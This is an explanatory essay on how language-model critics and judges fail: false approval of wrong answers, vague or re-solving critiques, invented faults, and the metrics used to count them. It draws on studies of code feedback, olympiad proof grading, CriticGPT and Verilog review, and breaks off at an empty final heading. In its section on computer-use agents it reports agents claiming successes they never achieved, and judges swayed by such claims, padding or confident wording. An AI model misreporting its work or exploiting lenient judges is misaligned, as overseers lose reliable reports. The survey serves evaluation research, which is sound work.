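# How language-model critics fail: false praise, vague feedback and ignoring the response being judged

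## What a critic does and how its critiques can fail

In research on language models, a critic is a model that judges an answer, either its own or another model's. Developers use critics when human checking is too slow or expensive and no program can check the answers automatically, as with a proof in ordinary prose or advice on a student's code. The critic's output then determines whether an answer is accepted, sent back for revision or rewarded in training, so a bad critique can harm both the final answer and the model being trained.

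A critic takes in a question, the response being judged and a set of instructions, but often does not have the correct answer. It returns a verdict, such as accept, reject or a score, and usually a critique, the written criticism that goes with the verdict. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contains a typical set of instructions. If the response is incorrect, the critic should state the key mistake, explain why it is wrong and suggest a short fix. It must not redo the full solution, and it must end with a single letter, T or F. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also gives its critic a rubric for grading mathematical proofs.

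Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, define critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". They call it self-critique when a model judges its own output and cross-critique when it judges another model's. Their definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of critique because it does not require advice or a better answer. The critic must find flaws in the response itself, so knowing the answer to the question is not enough to show the ability. The definition also does not rule out false objections, so a critic that objected to everything would, in a sense, miss no flaw. Their benchmark compensates for this by including correct responses as well as wrong ones.

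### Where critics work

One use of a critic is in a revision loop, where a model writes, the critic objects and the model writes again. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called Rethlas that works this way on proofs. One agent drafts a proof as a chain of lemmas. A second agent, which sees the draft and its references but not how the draft was produced, returns a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and repair hints. The loop stops only when both lists are empty, so it ends too early if the critic overlooks an error and never ends if the critic keeps inventing gaps. Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, runs a similar cycle of generating, verifying and correcting, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

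In training, the critic's verdict can serve as the reward. Shao and colleagues' critic lists the issues in a proof and then scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A second model learns by reinforcement to write proofs that score higher, so training also rewards proofs that the critic wrongly approves.

Critics also grade model outputs in benchmarks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs, then had the same models judge all of that feedback. Model judges are attractive because they save human labour. The team spent about 200 person-hours labelling the output of just five models.

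The last use of critiques is to help human evaluators, who read them and make the final decision. The most visible case at present is scientific peer review. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* that review by language models reached production scale in 2026.

Language models have been used as critics for only a few years. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques, and people found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them. In 2023, methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion had models criticise their own output and try again. The same year, in *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a small model specifically as a critic. When they compared it with rival models, they found most of the failures that researchers have studied since. Alpaca,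 an early open chat model, tended to praise every response. SelFee, a model built to give feedback on its own answers, gave vague feedback, ignored the response or answered the question instead of critiquing the response. These failures are not limited to those two models, which are long obsolete.

### One response and five critiques

A simple arithmetic problem can illustrate these failures side by side. The question is how many clips a shop sold in all if it sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The response is "48/2 = 22, so 48 + 22 = 70." The method and the addition are right, but half of 48 is 24, so the correct total is 72. Here are five critiques of that response.

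| Critique | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and correct | "Half of 48 is 24, not 22. That makes 24 clips in May and 72 in all, so 70 is wrong." | Reject |
| False praise | "The response halves April's sales and adds the two months. The answer is correct." | Accept |
| Vague | "The answer is not correct. The reasoning contains a mistake and needs more care." | Reject |
| Re-solving | "24 in May, so 72." | None stated |
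| Invented fault | "The answer is wrong because it leaves out April's sales. Add them to the total." | Reject |

The false praise is plausible because part of it is true. The response does halve and then add. But the praise also approves a result that nobody checked, so in a revision loop it would end revision with the answer still at 70.

The vague critique is true, but it would fit any wrong solution to any problem. It indicates that the response needs another check without indicating where the error is, so a model revising the response might find the slip or spoil the addition, which was correct.

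The re-solving critique gives the right total but doesn't discuss the response. A reader who compares the critique's 72 with the response's 70 can infer that the critic rejects the answer, but still has to find out where the 70 came from. Because the critic doesn't check the response's steps, the critique is only as reliable as the critic's own arithmetic.

The critique with the invented fault has the right verdict but a false reason, because the sum already includes April's 48 clips. A model that followed its advice would add 48 to 70 and get 118, which is further from the correct answer. If the response had been correct, the same complaint would have led to a good answer being rejected, which is the more familiar form of this failure.

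If we score only verdicts, false praise is the only one of the five critiques that clearly fails. The specific, vague and invented critiques all get full marks, and the re-solving one probably does too, once someone compares the totals. Luo and colleagues asked each model to analyse the response before judging it, but scored only the judgement, on the grounds that sound reasoning and a correct conclusion tend to go together. That may be good enough for a coarse ranking of models, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular critique is useful.

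### Deciding, locating, explaining, mending

A full critique does four jobs. It decides whether something is wrong, locates the error, explains why it is an error, and says how to mend it. The clip example shows that any one of these can fail while the other three succeed:

- Deciding fails in "Half of 48 is 24, not 22, so the total should be 72, but the method is sound: accept."
- Locating fails in "Reject: there is an arithmetic slip in the addition, and the total should be 72." The kind of error and the remedy are right, but the addition contains no slip.
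- Explaining fails in "Reject: 22 should be 24, because May's sales are half of the two months' total." The critic points at the right number for a wrong reason.
- Mending fails in "Reject: 22 is not half of 48. It should be 26, which makes 74."

Researchers have built tests and prompts around these separate jobs. The prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) numbers the steps of a solution and has the model return its reasoning and the number of the first wrong step, or 0 if there is none. *VLRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge reasoning about images, makes explanation and correction separate tasks, and the correction task requires no explanation. For models that call external tools, *CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates noticing that a call went wrong, categorizing the error and recovering from it.

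*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) grades simulated user replies by how much of the correction they supply. At the lowest level, the user says only that the answer is wrong. At the next, the user points to the problem without giving the solution, and at the highest, the user supplies the fix. In the clips example, the three replies would be "Wrong", "Are you sure about the 22?" and "Half of 48 is 24".

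A model can be much better at recognizing that a solution is wrong than at finding the error. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models about 3,000 worked solutions to school-level word problems, roughly half of them wrong, and asked for a verdict, the first wrong step and the reason for the error. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model they tested, rejected 91.8% of the wrong solutions when its prompt contained no examples. It both rejected the solution and found the first wrong step in 48.8% of all wrong solutions, and did both and gave the right reason in 46.3%. It therefore located the error in a little over half of the solutions it rejected, and explained about 95% of the errors it located correctly. These are old models and easy problems, and I would not apply the percentages to current systems, but the gap between rejecting a solution and locating its error is reason enough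 to distrust a verdict as evidence that the critique behind it is sound.

One part of a critique can be right while another is wrong. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, read the explanations that came with critics' verdicts and found that open-source models often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. Shao and colleagues noticed that training can leave this problem in place, because a critic rewarded for predicting the right score can earn the full reward while describing issues that do not exist. Jain and colleagues note that programming feedback can diagnose a bug correctly but propose an invalid fix, or the other way round.

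The jobs still help one another. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that telling models what type of error a solution contained raised average correction accuracy by 47.9%. A critique that only labels a solution "incorrect" leaves out this useful information.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Verdicts are the easiest part of a critique to count, and the counts fit in a two-by-two table. Suppose a critic judges 100 responses, 40 faulty and 60 correct, to questions like the one about the clips.

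| | Faulty responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critic rejects | 30 | 6 |
| Critic accepts | 10 | 54 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty responses that the critic rejects, here 30/40 or 75%. The false approval rate is the share of faulty responses that it accepts, 10/40 or 25%, so the two always add up to 100%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct responses that the critic rejects, 6/60 or 10%. It has to be reported separately because the detection rate doesn't measure it. A critic that rejected all 100 responses would have a detection rate of 100%, but its false rejection rate would also be 100%.

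Whether a critic's objection counts as a detection or a false rejection depends on how a study defines a faulty response. Zeng and colleagues' annotators marked a solution as wrong if it reached the right number by bad reasoning, whereas Luo and colleagues labelled mathematical responses by the final number alone. An objection to such a solution therefore counts as a detection under Zeng and colleagues' rule but as a false rejection under Luo and colleagues' rule.

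A critic's error rates also depend on the denominator. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model that graded answers to legal questions with human raters, and reports the model's errors as shares of all answers. The model wrongly accepted 0.9% and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Human raters found 28.0% of the answers incorrect and 72.0% correct, so the model's false approval rate was about 3% (0.9/28.0) and its false rejection rate was 15% (10.8/72.0). It erred towards severity, for instance by failing answers that were accurate but underspecified.

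The same conversion also raises the figure in a worse case. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a model acting as judge wrongly accepted 168 of 500 mathematical responses (33.6%) and wrongly rejected 81. Since those 81 were correct, at most 419 responses were faulty, so the false approval rate was at least 40%.

A user who sees only the accepted answers cares about what share of them are correct. In the table of 100 responses, the critic accepts 64, of which 54 are correct. That is about 84%, compared with 60% before filtering. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference the verifier gain. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if one drew new answers until the critic accepted one.

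Many papers report "true positives" and "false positives", but they use the terms in opposite senses. Lu and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) treat a correct response as the positive case, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the critic accepted. Kamoi and colleagues treat an error as the positive case, so their "recall" is the share of faulty responses caught. Zubeldia and colleagues, who plant errors in scientific papers and see which ones the reviewers find, also treat an error as the positive case, so a false positive is a baseless objection to a clean copy.

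| Rate | If a correct response is the positive case | If a found error is the positive case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | True negative rate | True positive rate, recall |
| False approval rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| False rejection rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |

A "high false positive rate" can thus mean that a critic is far too lenient or far too harsh, depending on how the paper defines a positive. When Shao and colleagues complain of high false positive rates in models that check proofs, they mean that the models are too lenient and often declare a proof valid despite obvious logical flaws.

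## False praise: approving answers that are wrong

A critic gives false praise when it approves a faulty response. For example, it might accept a wrong answer of 70 clips or give 6 points out of 7 to a proof that deserves 1.

Three different things can lie behind a false approval:

- The critic may have a general tendency to approve. A single bad verdict cannot reveal this. It takes a set of correct and faulty responses, on which such a critic will have a high false approval rate and a low false rejection rate.
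- The critic may fail to notice a particular error, because it lacks a fact or cannot follow a step. Its false approvals will then cluster on certain errors, and telling it to be more severe will mostly produce objections to other things.
- The critique may restate the response in polished words without checking it. "The response halves April's sales and adds the two months" is only a paraphrase. To expose it, change the 22 and 70 in the response to 24 and 72 and ask again. If the critique stays the same, it gives no sign that the critic did the arithmetic either time, even though the second verdict is right.

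Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate judgment error from judgment bias. A judge makes a judgment error when it misestimates the quality of a response because it lacks knowledge or reasoning. It shows judgment bias when its verdict shifts with something irrelevant, such as tone, length or layout, while the quality stays fixed. In one of their examples, a response gives the square root of 36 as 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers this response has missed a false multiplication, and Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier studies for calling such errors biases. Their scheme leaves out the general tendency to approve, which needs to be measured separately because a judge that accepted everything would respond to neither quality nor style.

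### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

Jain and colleagues made such a measurement when they had 14 models judge their own and one another's feedback on student programs, so the "response" being judged was itself criticism. The programs were incorrect Python solutions to 69 high-school assignments. For each program, a model received the code, the problem and the test cases, and wrote a corrected version with comments tied to line numbers. The judges received the test results and a worked example, along with instructions to list the student's mistakes, compare these with the fix, and only then mark each comment valid or invalid.

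People labelled comments from six of the models as valid or invalid. A comment was valid if it identified a problem, suggested an improvement or merely explained the code, and invalid if its advice was wrong or it referred to code the student had not written. By this fairly generous standard, 453 of 5,973 comments (about 7.5%) were invalid. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3.

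Most of the judges recognized over 96% of the valid comments, but they typically recognized under 25% of the invalid ones and approved the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized the most invalid comments (53.5%) and the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias", which they define purely by this asymmetry.

The judges also tended to miss the same invalid comments. About a quarter of these comments were missed by all 14 judges, and only 2% were caught by all 14. If each judge had independently missed 80% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed the same comment only about 4% of the time. So a general readiness to approve cannot fully explain the misses, because some errors were hard for every judge.

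### Why accuracy hides the problem

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. On a set of 4,000 comments, of which 300 (7.5%) are invalid, it would correctly accept 3,552 and correctly reject 75, making it right 90.7% of the time. A judge that approved everything would do better, at 92.5%. On a set with equal numbers of valid and invalid comments, the first judge would be right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

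| Judge | Accuracy, 7.5% invalid | Accuracy, half invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Accepts 96% of valid, rejects 25% of invalid | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.8% and 53.5%) | 81.5% | 68.7% |

The judges rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Anyone who chose a judge by its accuracy on the natural mix of comments would choose the one that doesn't evaluate them.

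False approvals also distort the estimate of how good the judged model is. Let g be the true share of valid outputs, a the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and d its detection rate. Jain and colleagues write the share of outputs that the judge will call valid, p, as

p = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − d)

The first term counts the valid outputs that the judge accepts, and the second counts the invalid ones it accepts. With g = 0.925, a = 0.96 and d = 0.25, the sum is 0.888 + 0.056, or about 94.4%.

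The inflation is only two points here, but it grows as the judged model gets worse. The same judge would give a reading of 85.5% for a model whose outputs are valid only half the time. Each point of true quality moves the reading by only 0.21 points (a + d − 1), so two models whose true quality differs by ten points appear to differ by about two. This compression is probably a bigger problem than the inflation for a developer deciding whether to switch models.

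With these rates, measured quality is too high only when true quality is below about 95%. Above that, it is too low because false rejections outnumber the few invalid outputs that are approved. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) contains the same result for a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, with the crossover at 75%. In Jain and colleagues' data, the judges mostly overestimated quality, but the largest single error was an underestimate. One judge rated 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments as valid, while people rated 92.8% as valid.

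### A veto and a regression

A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most judges lean towards approval. Jain and colleagues instead marked a comment invalid if at least four judges rejected it, reasoning that a rejection from a judge who seldom rejects is more informative than an approval. This veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Its largest error in estimating the quality of any of the six labelled models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

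It was also less affected by missing data. The judges initially returned no usable label for 9.7% of the comments, often because they garbled the required format. Before the team filled most of these gaps, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points.

The veto still approved 69% of the invalid comments, so its small error doesn't show that it judges well. On the typical mix, these false approvals add about 5.2 points to the estimate and false rejections subtract about 4.2, so the two nearly cancel. No other threshold would fix this. Even if one vote were enough to reject a comment, the quarter of invalid comments that received no reject votes would still pass, and up to 42% of the valid ones would be rejected. The choice of four votes also depended on human labels.

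The second correction uses human labels explicitly. It estimates 42 unknowns, the quality of each of the 14 models and two rates for each of the 14 judges, by finding the values that best reproduce the 196 observed readings (14 judges times 14 models). A penalty keeps the solution close to the human labels, with most weight on the detection rates. Without labels the method fails, with an error of 15.8 points, because good models and lenient judges explain high readings equally well. One labelled model makes it as accurate as the best vote, and five reduce the error to 1.2 points.

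That last figure, 1.2, is hard to compare with the veto's 2.8. With five of the six labelled models used for calibration, only one is left for testing, so the "maximum" error is the error on that one model, averaged over the six ways of choosing it. The veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. Jain and colleagues also report that, with four or more labelled models, even the worst choice of models beat the best vote, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than the two figures suggest.

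The regression estimates how many of a model's outputs are bad without identifying which ones. This helps someone comparing models, but not a student who has just received wrong advice. The regression also assumes that a judge's rates stay the same whichever model wrote the output, and its estimate is sensitive to small errors in those rates. In the example above, taking the detection rate to be 20% instead of 25% would turn a true quality of 92.5% into an estimate of 90.2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last two problems. Its method confines the judge's rates to the range that a small labelled sample makes plausible, and can estimate them separately for cases where the judge is more and less confident. With separate estimates, its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest competing method.

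Jain and colleagues' evidence comes only from short school programs and models from 2025 or earlier. The detection rate of under 25% might therefore reflect that task or those models more than critics in general.

### Grading olympiad proofs

Proofs are a harder test because a single bad step can invalidate a proof that looks complete and even reaches the right answer. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven people with olympiad or doctoral backgrounds examine model solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The faults were rarely subtle. The solutions generalized from a few examples, assumed what they were supposed to prove or cited theorems that do not exist. When the team asked models to tell the correct solutions from the fallacious ones, the models almost always failed. Checking only the final answer would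 not have exposed the faults, since DeepSeek R1 got 63.2% of the final answers right but none of the solutions behind those answers was fully correct.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) measured the grade inflation in points. Eleven models attempted the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad four times each, and two experts graded each solution out of 7, for a possible total of 42. Three models then graded the same solutions using the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer.

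| Author of the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

Petrov and colleagues describe the inflation as up to 22-fold. That figure comes from o3-mini, which gave its own proofs 19.5 points where the experts gave 0.9, and it is so large mainly because 0.9 is close to zero. The average is more informative: o3-mini added about 14 points out of 42. It also barely distinguished good work from bad, and gave its highest total to QwQ, which the experts had placed near the bottom. Subtracting 14 points from every total would remove the leniency but not correct the ranking. The newer o4-mini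 came much closer to the experts' scores, although it favoured proofs by OpenAI models.

*RefGrader* (2025) likewise found that a model grading a proof in a single pass predicted the real score poorly, though better than random.

Several 2026 models are still too lenient. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the same six problems and planted errors that matched particular deductions in the marking scheme, producing 48 flawed proofs with expert grades. Given the marking scheme and a reference solution, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview gave an average of 1.35 points too many out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.73 too many and Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. In the 2025 study, o3-mini's inflation works out at about 2.4 points per problem. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because most of the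 2025 attempts deserved almost no points, which left more room for inflation.

Asking the same model 16 times and taking the most common grade left these averages almost unchanged. MABGrader, a method from Ospanov and colleagues, had more success. It has the model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each justification is, with more attempts going to the promising grades. This cut the inflation to 0.20 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.34 for Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, but made Qwen3.5-27B too harsh by 0.98 points.

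A critic can have the right strictness on average and still be poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Removing the leniency raised Kimi-K2.5's agreement with the experts only from 0.20 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement and two experts reach 0.76.

### Agents that only claim to have finished

Agents that operate a browser or a desktop provide another test of critics, cleaner in some respects because the agent either completed its task or did not. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models judge 1,019 recorded runs from the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions. Three people had independently labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Since 57% of the runs had failed, a judge could not score well by approving everything.

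The most accurate judge, Claude-Opus-4-8, caught 88.9% of the failed runs and accepted 91.1% of the successful ones. Its detection rate is far higher than those for programming feedback, which rules out the claim that models in general cannot recognize bad work. Some of the improvement comes from newer models and some from the task, since GPT-4o, also one of Jain and colleagues' judges, caught 69.0% of the failed runs. A detection rate therefore describes a judge on a particular task, and the 25% figure can't be assumed to hold for other uses.

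Wrong acceptances again outnumbered wrong rejections, by three to one across all judges and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. A few models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, leaned towards strictness overall.

Sun and colleagues also assembled a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed, and raised the share of failures to 70%. Many of these runs end with the agent claiming a success it never achieved. Claude-Opus-4-8's detection rate fell to 69.7%, GPT-4o's to 17.2% and that of Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, to 1.5%. Because Sun and colleagues chose the set for difficulty, these figures don't measure performance in ordinary use, but they show how far a judge's detection rate can fall when a failure resembles a success.

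Pooling judges helped little here too. A majority vote of the best three gained about one point over the best one alone, because the three tended to err on the same runs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) explains that adding judges improves a vote only to the extent that their errors are independent.

### Why critics approve too much

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

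The least tested explanation for false praise is that models are trained to please. Chat models learn partly from people's ratings, and people like agreement, so the models learn a habit of agreeing that might carry over into judging. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation, although the name "agreeableness bias" suggests it. A proper test would have the same model judge the same responses before and after training on human ratings, and neither they nor the proof-grading studies did this.

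It is also unclear whom a sycophantic judge would be pleasing. Zhou and colleagues define sycophancy in a judge as a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user, but the judges of programming feedback had no user's opinion to agree with. The judges' prompt did present the comments as a teaching assistant's and warned that they might be invalid. Varying that description would have been an easy experiment. Sycophancy also has trouble explaining the strict judges, because if all chat models acquired the habit in training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash should not under-grade proofs.

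A better supported explanation is that critics treat fluent or confident text as a sign of correctness. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant features to responses, such as an invented reference work cited to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They counted only cases that the judge had got right before the change, so that ordinary mistakes would not be mistaken for bias. They found consistent effects across 18 judges.

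Newer models have lost some of these weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that the order of two responses now has little effect on LLM judges, but emotional tone and appeals to authority still sway them, and all five judges it tested showed a bias related to length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added harmless padding to responses and measured the resulting bias at 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the strongest ones.

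Most of these experiments ask a judge to choose between two responses. They show that style can change a preference, but they don't measure how often it makes a judge approve a single response that is wrong. For single responses, Jain and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave false rewards more than 80% of the time to inputs that contained no argument, such as "Thought process:" or bare symbols.

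Sun and colleagues come closest to testing the idea on ordinary responses. When they removed the agent's written reasoning and actions from the record, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge was given altered 5–7% of verdicts, no more than running the same judge twice. They conclude that judges give more weight to the agent's account than to the screenshots, and that this is why they approve failed runs. The experiment shows that judges depend on the text, but not quite that the text causes the leniency, because removing it also made the verdicts less accurate, by 7.2 points on average. A more decisive test would delete only the agent's closing claim of success and check whether the false approval rate fell.

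The remaining explanation is that the task is too hard for the critic. Researchers have tested this by making the task easier. Ospanov and colleagues compared grading with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, no model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53, and adding them raised agreement by 0.06 on average. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the reference solution. *RefGrader* also reports substantially better grading from a multi-step procedure that uses several reference solutions. Difficulty therefore causes some bad verdicts, but reducing it does not remove the leniency. All three graders in Petrov and colleagues' study were given a verified solution, yet their average totals were about 5 to 14 points too high.

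Difficulty also doesn't explain why critics err towards approval. A critic that cannot tell whether a proof is sound could just as well reject it. Qwen3.5-27B did something like this in another of Ospanov and colleagues' tests, where it ran without its reasoning phase. It gave 3.40 points too few without the reference material, but 1.54 too many with it. Approval would have been a sensible guess for the programming comments, since over nine in ten were valid. But most of the computer-use runs were failures, and the judges still leaned towards accepting them.

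The causes may well work together. When a critic cannot check a step, it has to rely on something else, and the response usually contains a confident claim of success. The hard computer-use runs fit this idea, since leniency was worst where the record read like that of a finished task. An experiment could test this by varying task difficulty and the confidence of the wording separately, to see whether confident wording raises the false approval rate most on the hardest tasks.

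## Invented faults, and why strictness is not discernment

Telling a critic to look harder for problems, an obvious remedy for false praise, risks making it report errors that aren't there or treat trivial points as serious. Suppose the response about the clips had correctly said, "48/2 = 24, so 48 + 24 = 72." A critic could still object to it in three ways.

| Objection | Example | Why it fails |
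|---|---|---|
| False claim about the response | "It leaves out April's sales." | The sum includes April's 48 clips. |
| False rule | "It divides before it adds, but addition must come first." | The description is accurate, but no such rule exists. |
| Nitpick | "The total has no unit." | The remark is true, but the answer is still right. |

A reader needs different knowledge to dismiss each one. They can dismiss the false claim by rereading the response and the false rule by doing some arithmetic. To dismiss the nitpick, they have to know what the questioner wanted, since an answer with a missing unit could lose marks in a physics exam. False rules are probably the most dangerous for people who consult a critic because they don't know the subject. A nitpick does little harm as a passing remark, but it becomes a failure when the critic overstates it or rejects the answer because of it.

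### CriticGPT finds more bugs and invents more

OpenAI met this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on planted and natural bugs. Contractors made the planted bugs by adding a subtle error to ChatGPT's code. They then described the error and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier rater had already noticed. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot.

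Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They used a seven-point scale to rate whether each critique caught the known bug and whether it missed any severe problem. They also answered separate questions about whether it contained at least one nitpick and at least one "fake problem".

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent around 50 minutes on each example. On natural bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also invented bugs and nitpicked far more often than people did, though less often than ordinary ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often by deleting comments, made these errors less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people working unaided.

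A critique can contain both a real discovery and an inflated complaint. In one sample, the code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir, but it just checked whether the path began with that name. CriticGPT's critique included a correct warning that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also included an objection to the function opening files only for reading, on the grounds that this "could create unintended vulnerabilities", although nobody had asked for write access.

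Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include false claims. McAleese and colleagues turned this trade-off into an adjustable setting. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques, scored them with a model that predicts human ratings, and added a bonus for every passage of code that the critique commented on. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also invented more. They could not say which setting would best improve ChatGPT's training data, because testing each one would have required a separate, expensive round of data collection.

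Training, unlike the bonus, let CriticGPT catch more of the natural bugs while making fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. A critic that catches more bugs may therefore have become better at its job or may merely complain more.

The study can't measure a false rejection rate, because every program in these tests contained a known bug. Its ratings of invented faults are also less reliable than its ratings of missed bugs, because raters agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a bug already described to them than on the other questions.

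### Critics that reject correct code

The newer *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) includes correct code, which is needed to calculate a false rejection rate. It contains 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. The two modules in a pair share a specification, but one passes its simulation tests and the other fails. Most of the faulty modules contain real mistakes made by code-writing models. Twelve critics saw one module at a time and labelled it correct or buggy.

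| Critic | False approval rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |

Over-rejection is common among these critics but not universal. Together they rejected 325 correct modules and missed 59 bugs, a ratio of 5.5 to one. But the last five models in the table made 252 of those rejections, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had slightly more missed bugs than wrongful rejections.

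This is the reverse of what Jain and colleagues found with feedback on student programs, and nobody has explained the difference. Mahmud's instructions warned the critics not to assume that code works because its syntax is valid, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Jain and colleagues also warned their judges that comments might be invalid.

According to Mahmud, critics rejected correct modules mainly because they applied false rules. They misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those on the width of numbers, and objected to legal features of SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. They also invented requirements about timing, resets or coding style that were not in the specification.

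In Python, false claims about the code seem to be more common. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks, then classified 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed there was a logic error, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 13.2% it claimed a boundary error, such as "less than" in place of "at most", while in 14.1% it added a requirement and in 11.7% it misread one. Complaints about speed or style were rare, although at least one prompt told the models to ignore indentation and missing type hints, which would have removed some nitpicks.

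Critics also invent faults in code that is faulty. Mahmud had models compare the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections with the real bugs, and a person checked every explanation the models called false. About 94% named the real bug, and the person confirmed that 48 were false. Even GPT-4.1, which rejected most of the correct modules, gave a false reason for only eight or nine of the 112 buggy modules it caught. It usually found the real bug in faulty code, so it wasn't simply guessing, although it often invented bugs in correct code.

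Objections to mathematical answers have held up better. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote questions for one another and challenged the answers by pointing to a specific error. Panels of other models upheld 566 challenges, rejected 10 and referred 44 to people. Even if all 44 were baseless, fewer than one in ten challenges would have failed.

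The rules were fairly demanding, since a critique failed if it was true but trivial, or if it blamed the wrong step of a wrong answer. But a critique that mixed a real error with a false one still counted as upheld, so the upheld critiques may include some invented faults. Some of the answers also came from weak models such as GPT-3.5, which gave the critics plenty of real errors to find. A high share of upheld critiques in that setting doesn't imply that the critics rarely reject correct answers.

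### Separating strictness from discernment

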